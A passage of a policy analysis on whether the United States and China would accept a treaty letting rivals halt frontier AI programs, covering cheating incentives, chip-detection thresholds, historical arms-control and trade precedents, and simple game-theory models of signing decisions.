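Each month of development also produces more progress as AI does more of the research. In Gan's model, going from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months at full speed. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A few months of cheating would therefore matter far more near the end than near the beginning.

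However, losing the lead temporarily does not necessarily mean losing the race. Gan considers a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause while the leader waits. The follower overtakes the leader, but then has nobody to copy, and its own research is much weaker. The leader restarts and still reaches the final stage first, in month 39.6. The cheating is disastrous for the leader only if the follower can do something decisive while it is ahead.

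### The fear of permanent second place

A country that is behind has the opposite fear, that a halt would preserve its rival's lead. If everyone obeyed a universal halt, China would stay seven months behind for as long as it lasted. The Soviet Union made a similar complaint in 1946, that the Baruch Plan would preserve an American monopoly. If the treaty let people keep using existing models, American companies and armed forces would have the better ones throughout. If lifting the halt required American consent, the United States could prolong its advantage by saying that the danger had not passed.

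A halt could be better or worse for China than continuing to race, depending on whether China would otherwise catch up or fall further behind. Aarne and Petrie warn that if AI progress accelerates itself, laggards may be unable to catch up while the growth continues. A government that expected this would rather be frozen seven months behind than fall two or three years behind, but one that expected to catch up would see a halt as locking in its disadvantage.

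The evidence is mixed on whether China is catching up with the US. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at around 3%, the smallest on record, while Ahmed estimates that China's lag could grow to nine months. Chinese leaders who believed the newspaper would have little reason to accept a halt now, but they would have more reason if they expected chip controls to slow China's progress.

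### A veto as leverage

Aarne and Petrie see a mutual veto mainly as leverage for winning a slowdown or shared technology, because a country that is behind could benefit from the right to call a halt without ever using it. They call the veto a less explosive variant of a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in which states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

Suppose the United States has a seven-month lead and China can order a six-month targeted halt of American programs. If China threatened to do so, the United States should prefer any settlement that reduced its lead by less than six months. It might agree to work at half speed for six months, which would cut the lead to four months without anyone ordering a halt or presenting any evidence of danger.

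A Chinese threat to halt American AI programs would be weaker if every halt applied to all countries, because China would have to stop its own programs too. The threat might still have some force if American companies earned much more from new models and so would lose more from a halt.

A leader could also compensate the laggard by giving it access to the leader's models. Aarne and Petrie suggest that secure chips might let another country run a model privately without being able to copy its weights or remove its safeguards. The leader could charge a market price but could not withdraw access later.

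American critics would probably call it extortion if a rival used its veto to win concessions. Aarne and Petrie see a reason to accept some of this, because a militarily powerful state that is falling behind in AI may feel pressure to use its military advantage while it still has one. A share in the technology or a say over its development might make that state less desperate. This argument is stronger for a nuclear-armed rival than for most countries, but it doesn't make the veto a better safety measure. Once governments trade vetoes for concessions, it is harder to tell whether a government is honestly warning of a danger or bargaining.

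### What a false alarm costs

A state that calls a universal halt on false grounds stops its own developers too and loses whatever its next models would have earned. If each power can order targeted halts, the victim can retaliate with one of its own. If the two countries each halted the other for six months, the American lead would still be seven months, and developers in third countries would be six months closer to both.

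The accuser would also lose credibility. After one or two false alarms, other governments would demand stronger evidence and might ignore a real danger. The accused country might leave the treaty, and the accuser would then have no right to halt that country's AI program.

These drawbacks should discourage routine misuse, but they are less likely to deter a single false alarm at a decisive moment. If AI development were speeding up sharply and a few months could decide who came out ahead, a country that was behind might sacrifice its credibility because it did not expect to need it again.

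### Whether China would sign and cheat

Dodge and Hochberg argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat (*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, in the journal of the National Institute for Public Policy, 2026). They expect Americans to obey a treaty because US courts would enforce it, and the Chinese Communist Party to ensure that China does not comply. China is behind in models and chips, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down while it tried to speed up. McBride and Thierer write that AI safety agreements will never bind illiberal states, and that other countries would use new American limits to catch up or even pull ahead.

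China gains from slowing others down only if it slows down less than they do, so the argument depends on China cheating and other countries failing to detect it or respond. Dodge and Hochberg offer Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty as a precedent. By their own account, other governments knew about those violations but lacked the will to respond. This precedent is a serious reason to worry about enforcement, but it does not show that inspectors would miss a violation.

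They probably also overstate how firmly a treaty would bind American companies. Under the 2006 ruling on methyl bromide, a later halt order might have no force in American courts unless Congress had provided for it. McBride and Thierer say that nations cheat when their security or prosperity is threatened, and China would surely expect the same of the United States. An American program that secretly worked at half speed during a six-month universal halt would extend its lead by three months, to ten.

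Dodge and Hochberg call meaningful verification almost impossible, in a part of the article that a footnote says the AI model Claude largely wrote. They point out that a single model can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign, with no change that an inspector could see. This is a good objection to policing how people use AI, but it is less persuasive against a limit on training, which needs many chips and a lot of electricity. Their preferred policy, denying advanced chips to China as broadly as possible, also requires governments to know where the chips are. The smuggling cases they cite show that governments do not yet track chips well enough to enforce either policy.

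*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats a facility with the equivalent of about 10,000 H100 chips as large enough to detect. This is a single analysis, and it does not establish the smallest size that could be detected. If nothing smaller were detectable, a cheater could run just under 10,000 H100s at full capacity and reach the 10^24 FLOP threshold for the ban in the MIRI draft in little more than a day.

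Hidden chips would also gain a laggard proportionally more time if computing power has diminishing returns. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles its speed. Suppose a Chinese developer normally used 100,000 H100s for research. To work at half speed, it would need to hide 25,000, well above the number that inspectors could supposedly detect. With 10,000, it could work at about a third of normal speed, and a six-month halt would gain it nearly two months. Cheating on this scale would be worthwhile, but it would not quickly erase a seven-month lead.

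This estimate may be too reassuring. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that it barely investigates active concealment and does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Scher and colleagues think large secret state-run AI facilities probably do not exist today but could appear as governments recognize the stakes. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that studies of verification could guide evaders.

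Inspectors could deter cheating without catching every violation. In Gan's illustrative game, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if the other finds out in time and restarts its own program. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%. But at that level, an attempt would still succeed 68% of the time, so a government that had misjudged its rival's incentives would be poorly protected. The rate of discovery would also have to double over two years to maintain the same deterrent, because growing computing power would leave less time to respond.

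### A leader that fears its own program

A state that fears losing its lead may still be better off halting if its program is dangerous. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In this model, a state that considers the catastrophe bad enough compared with the value of winning is better off pausing, even if the other state keeps racing.

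Gan's simulations give a similar result under much more pessimistic assumptions. If both countries race at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, the chance falls to 29%. If both pause, it falls to 27%, so most of the benefit comes from the leader's pause. These figures rest on the large assumption that the first country to finish can end the danger from both programs. Still, they show that a halt China ordered for selfish reasons could benefit the United States.

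A leading state that fears disaster is also easier to exploit. Roussel and colleagues describe a case they call "Subversion", in which the leader pauses out of fear and the laggard, which is less afraid, races to overtake it. Their model more often predicts that both states race when they are nearly level.

The leader's fear of a race can also undermine deterrence. When Gan puts the simulated risks into the game, a race is so dangerous at first that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart after discovering that the follower cheated. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it from cheating. The threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race easier to survive.

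Fear of AI's dangers deters cheating best when both governments share it. A laggard that overtook a halted leader would be running the most dangerous program in the world, and Gan assumes that it would have learned about safety only half as fast as a leader working at full speed. But governments that agreed about the danger would still need inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a scenario in which an incident persuades the world that stopping entirely would be ideal, but Washington and Beijing each still worry that the other will keep racing.

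## What major powers have accepted and refused in other treaties

The United States, China and Russia have all signed treaties under which other states can send inspectors to their territory or tighten their environmental limits. All three have also let judges rule on their trade policies. So major powers sometimes accept binding decisions by others. But none of these treaties lets anyone stop a major power's main security program, and the same governments have escaped or ignored several decisions that hurt them.

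### How often states hand over binding power

Guzman and Landsidle (2008), in *The Myth of International Delegation*, looked for treaties that let an international body bind states on matters they care about. They found very few cases, even with Bradley and Kelley's broad definition of delegation and examples taken from the writers who fear delegation most. The two largest are the European Union and the UN Security Council. In most of the others, the decisions were technical, objecting states could opt out, or the members in practice acted only by consensus.

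The EU provides the best example of a major power submitting to others. France, a permanent member of the UN Security Council, must obey EU laws that it voted against and rulings of the EU's court. But EU decisions on foreign and defence policy generally need unanimity, so the other members could not outvote France to stop a French weapons program. The United Kingdom, the only other permanent member to join the EU, left in 2020. Guzman and Landsidle attribute the EU to unique circumstances after the Second World War and see no sign that its members want similar arrangements with anyone else.

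Koremenos found delegation far more often, but also counted weaker kinds. Guzman and Landsidle point out that none of the nearly one hundred agreements in Koremenos's sample lets a third party make new rules. Seven let the members make them jointly, and some of those may require unanimity.

Their survey is not a random sample, and they admit that it is hard to prove a negative. They were also writing to reassure Americans who thought international organisations were taking over. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (2012), in the Harvard Law Review, cites their finding as a contrary view. Still, they are unlikely to have missed a treaty that let outsiders halt a great power's weapons program, because such a treaty would be famous.

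### The test-ban talks and the yearly quota

Twelve years after the Baruch Plan, the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Experts from both sides had met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and designed a monitoring network of 170 to 180 land stations and ten ships. Seismographs could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site, and the three governments had to agree on who could send them.

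The Soviet Union at first wanted a veto over all substantive operations of the control system for a nuclear test ban, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. The United States wanted fact-finding to be as automatic as possible. In 1961 the Soviet Union proposed replacing the control commission's single administrator with a council of three, one Western, one Communist and one neutral, which could act only unanimously. It later dropped that demand.

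The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, thought the West wanted inspections in order to spy. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation* records what the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told President Eisenhower in March 1959 about a conversation with Khrushchev. Khrushchev had complained that there were some 2,000 earthquakes a year and that any of them would give the West a plausible reason to inspect. Macmillan had answered that the Soviet Union was asking for a double veto, first over sending an inspection team and then over its conclusions. He suggested that if the number of visits worried Khrushchev, they could set a yearly limit and give each side a share. Khrushchev called this an interesting idea.

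The quota soon changed the Soviet position on the veto. At the end of April, the American diplomat Villard reported in *Telegram Supnu 401 From Geneva* that the Soviet negotiators had said flatly that they would drop the veto on sending teams if the two sides agreed on a quota. They would not even require the control commission to approve each visit. In August, The Spectator (1959) reported that the Russians had given up their demand for a veto but were still quibbling about the quota. A great power had agreed in principle to let its main enemy send inspectors to its territory without its consent, as long as the number of visits was limited.

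The two sides never agreed on the size of the inspection quota. The Soviet negotiators called it a political decision and refused to tie it to the number of suspicious events. The Americans wanted the quota to reflect how many inspections they needed to catch a violation, and that number was growing. James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, said that new data had raised the number of earthquakes that needed checking each year from between 20 and 100 to about 1,500. In theory, a state could also hide an underground test by reducing its signal to a tenth or less.

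Eisenhower doubted that the plan would work. In the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, he compared perhaps 25 inspections a year with 2,000 earthquakes that instruments could not distinguish from tests. If inspectors chose among those earthquakes at random, a single secret test would have about a 1% chance of being inspected, and a state that carried out ten would have about a 12% chance of at least one inspection. Inspectors would have improved those odds by choosing the most suspicious events.

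The gap narrowed over the next four years. Kennedy told Khrushchev that the United States had lowered its demand from between 12 and 20 inspections a year to between eight and ten, and that he had hoped the Soviet Union would make a matching move from its figure of two or three. By April 1963 the West was asking for seven and the Soviet Union was offering three. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963) contains a joint letter in which Kennedy and Macmillan told Khrushchev that a difference of four should not be impossible to resolve.

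They suggested a quota covering several years, so that a state could use more inspections in a suspicious year and fewer in a quiet one. In *Message From President Kennedy to Prime Minister Macmillan*, Kennedy was also willing to let states "borrow" inspections between years. Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* reported that the West had offered about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. But by then Khrushchev was hinting that he might withdraw even his offer of three.

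A difference of four inspections a year seems too small to explain the failure. The two sides also disagreed about how large an area inspectors could search, the nationality of the teams and which events justified a visit. The Soviet Union wanted to agree on the number of inspections before settling these details, while the West wanted to settle the details first. Each feared making a concession and getting no treaty in return. Khrushchev may also have wanted to hide more than his missiles. The U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* quotes the American ambassador in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, who thought in 1962 that Khrushchev mainly wanted to conceal how weak the Soviet Union was. This was one diplomat's guess, but it fits Coe and Vaynman's argument that states refuse inspections that could help a rival defeat them.

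The public dispute probably also exaggerated how much the veto mattered. At the March 1959 meeting, Macmillan said that if the talks broke down, the West should make sure they broke down over the veto and not over the technical problems. American officials agreed. A Soviet demand that sounded unreasonable was a better public explanation for failure than the West's own doubts about detecting tests.

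While they negotiated, the three powers also observed an informal halt to testing, which any of them could end without the others' permission. None of them tested from late 1958 until the Soviet Union announced on August 30, 1961 that it would resume. It exploded a device two days later, so it had clearly been preparing during the halt. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks.

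The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving out underground tests. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side believed it could detect violations from outside. Negotiators finished it within ten days, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. It created no body that could decide anything against a member's wishes. An amendment needs the support of a majority of the parties, including all three original parties, so any of those three can block a stricter ban. When a conference met in January 1991 to consider extending the ban to underground tests, the United States said in advance that it would block the change.

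### Challenge inspections that nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, went much further. It has 193 parties, including the United States, China and Russia. Its *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* allows any party that suspects a violation to request an inspection of any site on another party's territory. The inspected state has no right to refuse and may get only 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country.

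The Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, can cancel a challenge inspection that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. It must do so within 12 hours and by three-quarters of all its members, and the accuser and the accused do not vote. The Council has 41 members, so cancelling takes 31 votes, and the inspection goes ahead if 11 members do not vote to cancel it. If the accuser and the accused both sit on the Council, they count as two of the 11.

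If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead. The United States and China have already signed a treaty with a tougher inspection rule than the MIRI draft, which would let each country block inspections of its own sites.

A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention burdens a state much less than a halt would. The inspected state may keep the team outside the site for up to 108 hours after the team enters the country, and it may protect sensitive equipment and data unrelated to chemical weapons. If inspectors find a violation, the members can suspend the state's rights under the convention, recommend collective measures or refer the case to the Security Council, where a permanent member could veto any further action. The convention also covers weapons that its members have promised to give up, whereas both powers want to keep their frontier AI programs.

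The United States also reserved a right in its own law to refuse inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Title 22 of the U.S. Code allows the president to deny a request to inspect any American facility if the inspection may threaten national security interests. The convention contains no such exception, so a president could legally refuse an inspection under U.S. law while violating the convention. If the owner of a site withholds consent, the government must first obtain a criminal search warrant from a judge, based on probable cause.

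No president has had to decide, because no state has requested a challenge inspection in the 28 years since the convention took effect, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (July 2025). Inspectors still train for one, but 51 of the 193 parties had not yet named the airport or other entry point that a team would use. The OPCW warned that such gaps could delay a response.

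Governments did suspect violations during those years. A week after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. The OPCW has investigated in Syria and elsewhere, but under other arrangements. Governments may have avoided challenge inspections because they feared retaliatory requests, or because an accuser would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. The convention shows that great powers will sign a duty to admit inspectors they cannot veto, but it does not show that they would actually let those inspectors in.

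A major power that refuses nothing can still weaken an inspectorate by not paying its dues. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid, and might have to pause its work destroying banned munitions in Syria.

### Majority votes on the ozone layer

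Once the parties to the Montreal Protocol have agreed to control a chemical that damages the ozone layer, they can adopt "adjustments" that phase it out faster and bind every party, including those that voted against them. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, an adjustment can pass with a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones, so neither the United States nor China can block one alone.

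The original 1987 rule required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, which gave heavy users more influence. In 1990 the parties replaced this requirement with separate majorities of rich and poor countries. This protects each group from the other without giving any single country a veto, but it works only because both groups are large. If an AI treaty required a majority of the states with frontier AI programs, and only the United States and China qualified, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto.

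According to Guzman and Landsidle, the parties to the Montreal Protocol had made every adjustment by consensus as of 2008, without ever using the two-thirds vote. The possibility of a vote may have encouraged holdouts to compromise, but no great power had been forced to obey an adjustment it opposed. Even an imposed adjustment would only have changed how fast a state gave up a chemical it had already agreed to control. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes, so a faster phaseout cost them money, but their customers could still buy refrigerators.

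### Trade rulings that the loser cannot block

The World Trade Organization (WTO) gave its judges more authority over major powers than almost any other international body has had. When one member accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel hears the case, and from 1995 the loser could appeal to an Appellate Body of seven members. The ruling became binding unless all WTO members, including the winner, agreed to reject it, so the loser had no veto. Under the previous system, the loser could block a ruling because it took effect only if everyone accepted it.

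Great powers obeyed some important rulings. In November 2003 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled against American steel tariffs, and President George W. Bush lifted them the next month, before the European Union could impose the sanctions it had prepared. In 2014 the Appellate Body ruled against Chinese limits on exports of rare earths, metals that electronics and weapons makers need. China removed its export quotas and duties the following year. This is probably the best evidence that China will change a strategic policy because outsiders ruled against it, although China could still influence the rare-earth market in other ways.

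If a state refuses to comply with a ruling, the WTO can only allow the winner to impose trade sanctions, up to the value of the harm the winner suffered. Guzman and Landsidle conclude that WTO members can ignore a ruling when obeying it would be too burdensome. They also name the selection of Appellate Body members as one of the political checks on that body's power.

The United States later used that check to shut the Appellate Body down. Appointments required consensus, although rulings did not, and from 2017 the United States blocked every new appointment, arguing that the Appellate Body had exceeded its powers. Hearing an appeal required three members, and by December 2019 only one was left. A state that loses before a panel can now keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. The United States did this in January 2023, after panels rejected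 its claim that tariffs on steel and aluminium protected its national security. It maintained that the WTO had no authority to judge what its security required.

An AI council would have the same weakness if any power could block the appointment of its experts or the renewal of its budget, because a state that had given up its vote on halts could still keep the council from ordering one. The American security objection is more worrying for such a council than the blocked appointments. The United States tolerated binding rulings for more than twenty years while they concerned ordinary trade, but it denied their authority as soon as they concerned a decision it classed as national security.

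### The Iran snapback

In the 2015 nuclear deal, China and Russia gave up their power to protect another state, Iran, from renewed UN sanctions. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from those sanctions. The other parties were the five permanent members of the Security Council, Germany and the European Union. They wanted a way to restore the sanctions quickly if Iran broke the deal, but China or Russia could have vetoed an ordinary resolution to do so.

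They solved the problem by reversing the question that the Council voted on. Any state in the deal could notify the Council that Iran had seriously failed to keep its promises. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to continue the relief. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution, and no other state could stop it. This clause, known as the snapback, was due to expire in October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect.

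The United States tried to use the snapback in 2020, two years after it had left the deal. Most Council members said it no longer had the right, and the sanctions did not return. France, Germany and the United Kingdom tried in August 2025. On September 19, a resolution to continue the relief won only four of the nine votes it needed, so it failed without a veto. A Chinese and Russian proposal to delay the sanctions by six months failed a week later, and the old resolutions came back into force at the end of the month.

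Those resolutions include a binding order to Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, so the snapback is the closest precedent for a halt that one state can trigger. One government's notice, followed by 30 days without agreement, was enough to restore a ban on a sensitive national program. But the snapback could not force Iran to comply. Iran rejected the result, and China and Russia called the move legally void and refused to recognise the restored sanctions.

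China and Russia had accepted the snapback partly because they would not be its target. They gave up their veto over renewed sanctions on Iran's nuclear program for ten years, and they did not want Iran to have a bomb either. The sanctions also bound them, since every UN member had to stop selling Iran certain arms and nuclear equipment. When the sanctions returned and they could not veto them, China and Russia denied that they had any obligation to apply them. The United States and China might accept a similar clause that let either of them trigger a halt in a third country, but the snapback gives little reason to expect them to accept one that could be triggered against themselves.

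### Nicaragua and the South China Sea

In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) for mining its harbours and arming the Contra rebels. The United States had accepted the court's general jurisdiction in 1946, with some exceptions, and it first argued that the court had no jurisdiction over this case. When the court disagreed, the United States stopped taking part and then withdrew its acceptance. In June 1986 the court ruled that the United States had broken international law, and that it must stop and pay compensation. Congress approved $100 million in further aid to the rebels that year. In October the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution, supported by 11 members, that called for compliance with the ruling. A new Nicaraguan government dropped the case in 1991 without receiving the compensation.

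China behaved similarly over the South China Sea. It joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996. If two members of that convention cannot settle a dispute and have not chosen the same court, either can take it to a temporary arbitration tribunal. The Philippines did this in 2013. China refused to take part, arguing that it had excluded disputes of this kind. In July 2016 the tribunal ruled that China's claim to historic rights over resources in most of the sea had no legal basis. China called the ruling null and void, and its coast guard has continued to enforce the claim against Philippine ships.

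Guzman and Landsidle wrote in 2008 that temporary tribunals, like the one that later heard the South China Sea case, posed little danger to sovereignty. That tribunal ruled against the core of a Chinese territorial policy, so they underestimated how far such a body might go. But they were right that a powerful state could ignore its ruling. Neither the Nicaragua judgment nor the South China Sea award came with a penalty large enough to change the losing state's policy.

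Both governments had accepted a general procedure long before they knew what cases they would face under it. Nicaragua sued 38 years after the American acceptance, and the Philippines brought its case 17 years after China joined the convention. States seem to have learned from such surprises. Guzman and Landsidle report that about 60% of UN members accepted the ICJ's general jurisdiction in 1950 but only about a third did by 2008. Among the five permanent members of the Security Council, only the United Kingdom still did. Between 1961 and 1987 the court relied on that jurisdiction only twice, in the Nicaragua case and in a dispute over French nuclear tests in which France refused to take part from the start.

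### What the accepted arrangements have in common

Great powers have accepted arrangements that give them no individual veto. None can block a challenge inspection, an ozone adjustment or a WTO ruling on its own, and the Soviet Union was willing to drop its veto over sending test-ban inspectors. In several cases, a decision took effect unless a large group stopped it. These examples weaken the argument, based on the Security Council, that a great power will never join a body without a veto.

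In each arrangement that major powers accepted, governments knew in advance roughly how much a decision could affect them. A quota limits the number of visits, an ozone adjustment covers only listed chemicals, and WTO sanctions cannot exceed the harm the winner suffered. The snapback could restore only sanctions that the Council had already approved once. A council's power to halt any AI program it considers dangerous, for as long as it likes, has no such limit. It looks more like the general jurisdiction that the United States abandoned in 1985. A quota on AI halts would bring the worst case closer to what states have accepted before.

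The decisions that great powers accepted also concerned things they could do without, or mainly affected someone else. Chemical weapons are the most important apparent exception, but the great powers had already decided to give them up, and others could only order a search. Governments refused rulings that affected interests they considered vital, as in the disputes over Nicaragua, the South China Sea and the steel tariffs. Frontier AI is much closer to those interests than to the things great powers could do without.

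Most of the arrangements gave states something in return that they could not easily get alone. The same rules that exposed the United States to foreign inspections and trade cases also let it send inspectors to a suspected Russian chemical plant and win trade cases against China. This reciprocity is probably why great powers signed, and a mutual right to halt AI programs would offer it too. But it works best when the parties expect to accuse and be accused about equally often, and a leader in AI might expect to be the accused most of the time.

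Every arrangement left the major powers a way out. They could withdraw, withhold funding from the institution or block the appointment of its judges, rely on an exception in their own law, or disobey and accept the damage to their reputation. The test-ban treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention require about three months' notice to leave, the WTO six months and the Montreal Protocol a year. Finke finds that arms control and environmental treaties mainly provide for states that want to leave early and do not define when the whole agreement should end.

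A right to withdraw from a treaty does not always reassure a government, because withdrawing can be politically difficult. In March 1959 Macmillan suggested that the West could accept a nuclear test ban with imperfect inspections and withdraw if it suspected cheating. Eisenhower answered that world opinion would make withdrawal very difficult. An AI treaty could make it harder still. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires no more notice than the Montreal Protocol, but a departing state would also lose free use of its large chip clusters. None of the treaties discussed here that the great powers have accepted requires a state to give up the means of resuming the restricted activity before it can withdraw.

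## When accepting a foreign stop would be rational

A government that considered only its own interests would accept a foreign veto if it expected to do better inside the agreement than outside it. That would depend on how dangerous it thought a race was, how likely it was to win, how often others would misuse the veto, and what its rivals could do to it if it refused. Nobody can measure these things well, but simple models show which of them matter most.

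### A model of when states keep an agreement

Aarne and Petrie offer such a model for two major powers. Each power either keeps an AI agreement or secretly breaks it to get ahead. If both keep it, the balance of power stays roughly as it is and each gets a payoff of 1. If one breaks it, the other eventually finds out and an unrestricted race follows. Three quantities then matter:

- U(W) is the value of winning the race safely, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement.
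- P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or loss of control over AI.
- P(W|D) is the chance that the first state to break the agreement ("D" stands for "defect") wins the race, if there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe. Neither state gains by breaking the agreement as long as

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

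If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the agreement holds as long as the first state to break it would have less than a 74% chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size would value winning at between 2 and 10, while a state content with its present position would value it at close to 1. They based the 10% on a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They raised the figure because respondents' answers allowed for the possibility that countries would coordinate.

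The limit depends heavily on how much a government values winning. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls from 74% to 56%, so a government that badly wanted dominance might break the agreement for a slight advantage.

If a race is dangerous enough, even a state that was sure to win would keep the agreement. Setting P(W|D) to 1 shows that this happens when P(doom) is greater than 1 − 1/U(W). Aarne and Petrie mistakenly give the threshold as 1/U(W). If winning is worth 1.5, the correct threshold is 33% and theirs is 67%, so they overstate how much danger is needed to keep such a state in the agreement. The two formulas agree when winning is worth 2. Above that, the error makes agreements look safer than they are. If winning is worth 4, cooperation would be safe by their formula at any risk above 25%, but the true threshold is 75%. At a 30% risk, a state with an even chance of winning would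 break the agreement, because it would expect 4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.4 from breaking it and only 1 from keeping it. The 74% figure does not depend on the mistaken formula.

A cheater's gain also depends on how quickly the other side can respond. If the agreement relies on inspections, a state that discovers cheating can restart its own work at once, so Aarne and Petrie expect P(W|D) to stay fairly close to 50%. If the chips themselves enforce the rules, a state that has secretly found a way around them can race ahead while its rival's chips remain restricted. Hardware enforcement could therefore make cheating harder but more rewarding. But an inspection-based agreement could collapse faster, because both sides would still have large amounts of unrestricted computing power.

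### Whether the leader would sign

A state deciding whether to sign an agreement faces nearly the same choice, except that one side may start well ahead. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning a race, and values winning at 1.5, the agreement at 1, and losing or catastrophe at 0. If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, so the leader refuses to sign. At a 20% risk, racing is worth only 0.96, and the leader accepts. The two options are equal at a risk of about 17%.

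| Risk of catastrophe in a race | Value of racing to the leader | Value of racing to the laggard | Leader's gain from signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.08 | 0.27 | −0.08 |
| 15% | 1.02 | 0.26 | −0.02 |
| 20% | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 30% | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 40% | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Aarne and Petrie write that a state with an 80% chance of winning might still want to join, given plausible values for the other quantities. That is true, but with their own values, 1.5 and 10%, the state would refuse.

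The laggard gains much more from the agreement than the leader does. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could offer the leader concessions, which at a 10% risk would have to be worth just over 0.08 to the leader. The laggard would probably still gain from the agreement after making them, though a concession worth 0.08 to Washington might be a much larger or smaller loss for Beijing.

Which side is harder to persuade depends on how the agreement affects the lead. Aarne and Petrie assume a very equal agreement, so the leader gives up an advantage by signing. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a pause makes AI safer but the contest continues, and the leader is still likely to win. In a winner-takes-all race where both sides have a fairly good idea of what it takes to build superintelligence, their formulas imply that a leader with an 80% chance of winning would pause alongside its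 rival even if it thought a catastrophe only 4% as bad as winning was good. The laggard would join only if it thought a catastrophe about three times as bad as winning was good. A treaty that froze the American lead would therefore be harder for China to accept than for the United States, and the reverse would be true of a treaty that put the two countries on an equal footing.

### The price of wrongful and missed halts

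Cooperation has a payoff of 1 only if the agreement works perfectly. In practice, a foreign veto would sometimes stop harmless programs. Let w be a state's expected loss from these wrongful halts, meaning the chance of one multiplied by the damage it does. The state then accepts the agreement only if 1 − w is greater than the value of racing.

At a 20% risk of catastrophe, the leader in the example accepts only if w, the expected loss from wrongful halts as a share of the agreement's value, is below 0.04. It can tolerate up to a 40% chance of a wrongful halt if the loss would equal a tenth of the agreement's value, but only an 8% chance if the loss would equal half. A laggard that used halts to catch up could easily push the chance above that limit.

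The agreement would also miss some real dangers. Let m be the chance of a catastrophe that remains under the agreement, and c the value to the state of any concessions it receives. For small values, the state accepts if

w + m − c < 1 − U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W),

where P(W) is its chance of winning a race with no agreement. For the leader facing a 20% risk, the right-hand side is 0.04. Even if there were no wrongful halts, the agreement would have to cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to below 4% before the leader would sign without concessions.

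This makes it difficult to choose a decision rule. Take the two states from the earlier example, each of which judges 10% of harmless programs and 80% of dangerous ones to be dangerous. Suppose they are judging one program with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a halt is their only protection. If both must agree to a halt, they fail to halt 36% of dangerous programs, which leaves a 7.2% risk of catastrophe. That risk is too high for the leader, however small the loss from a wrongful halt.

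If either state can order a halt, the remaining risk is only 0.8%, but the chance of a wrongful halt rises to about 15%. The leader accepts this rule as long as its loss from a wrongful halt would be less than about 0.21. The consensus rule best protects the leader from its rival's false alarms, but in this example it leaves too much of the danger the leader signed to avoid. This is less of a problem for dangers at home, because a government can always stop its own program but, under the consensus rule, not a rival's program that it alone considers dangerous.

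The calculation also assumes that both states vote honestly. If the rival voted to stop every program, the chance of a wrongful halt would be 80%, and the leader would accept only if its loss from each wrongful halt were less than 0.05.

### How far the assumptions matter

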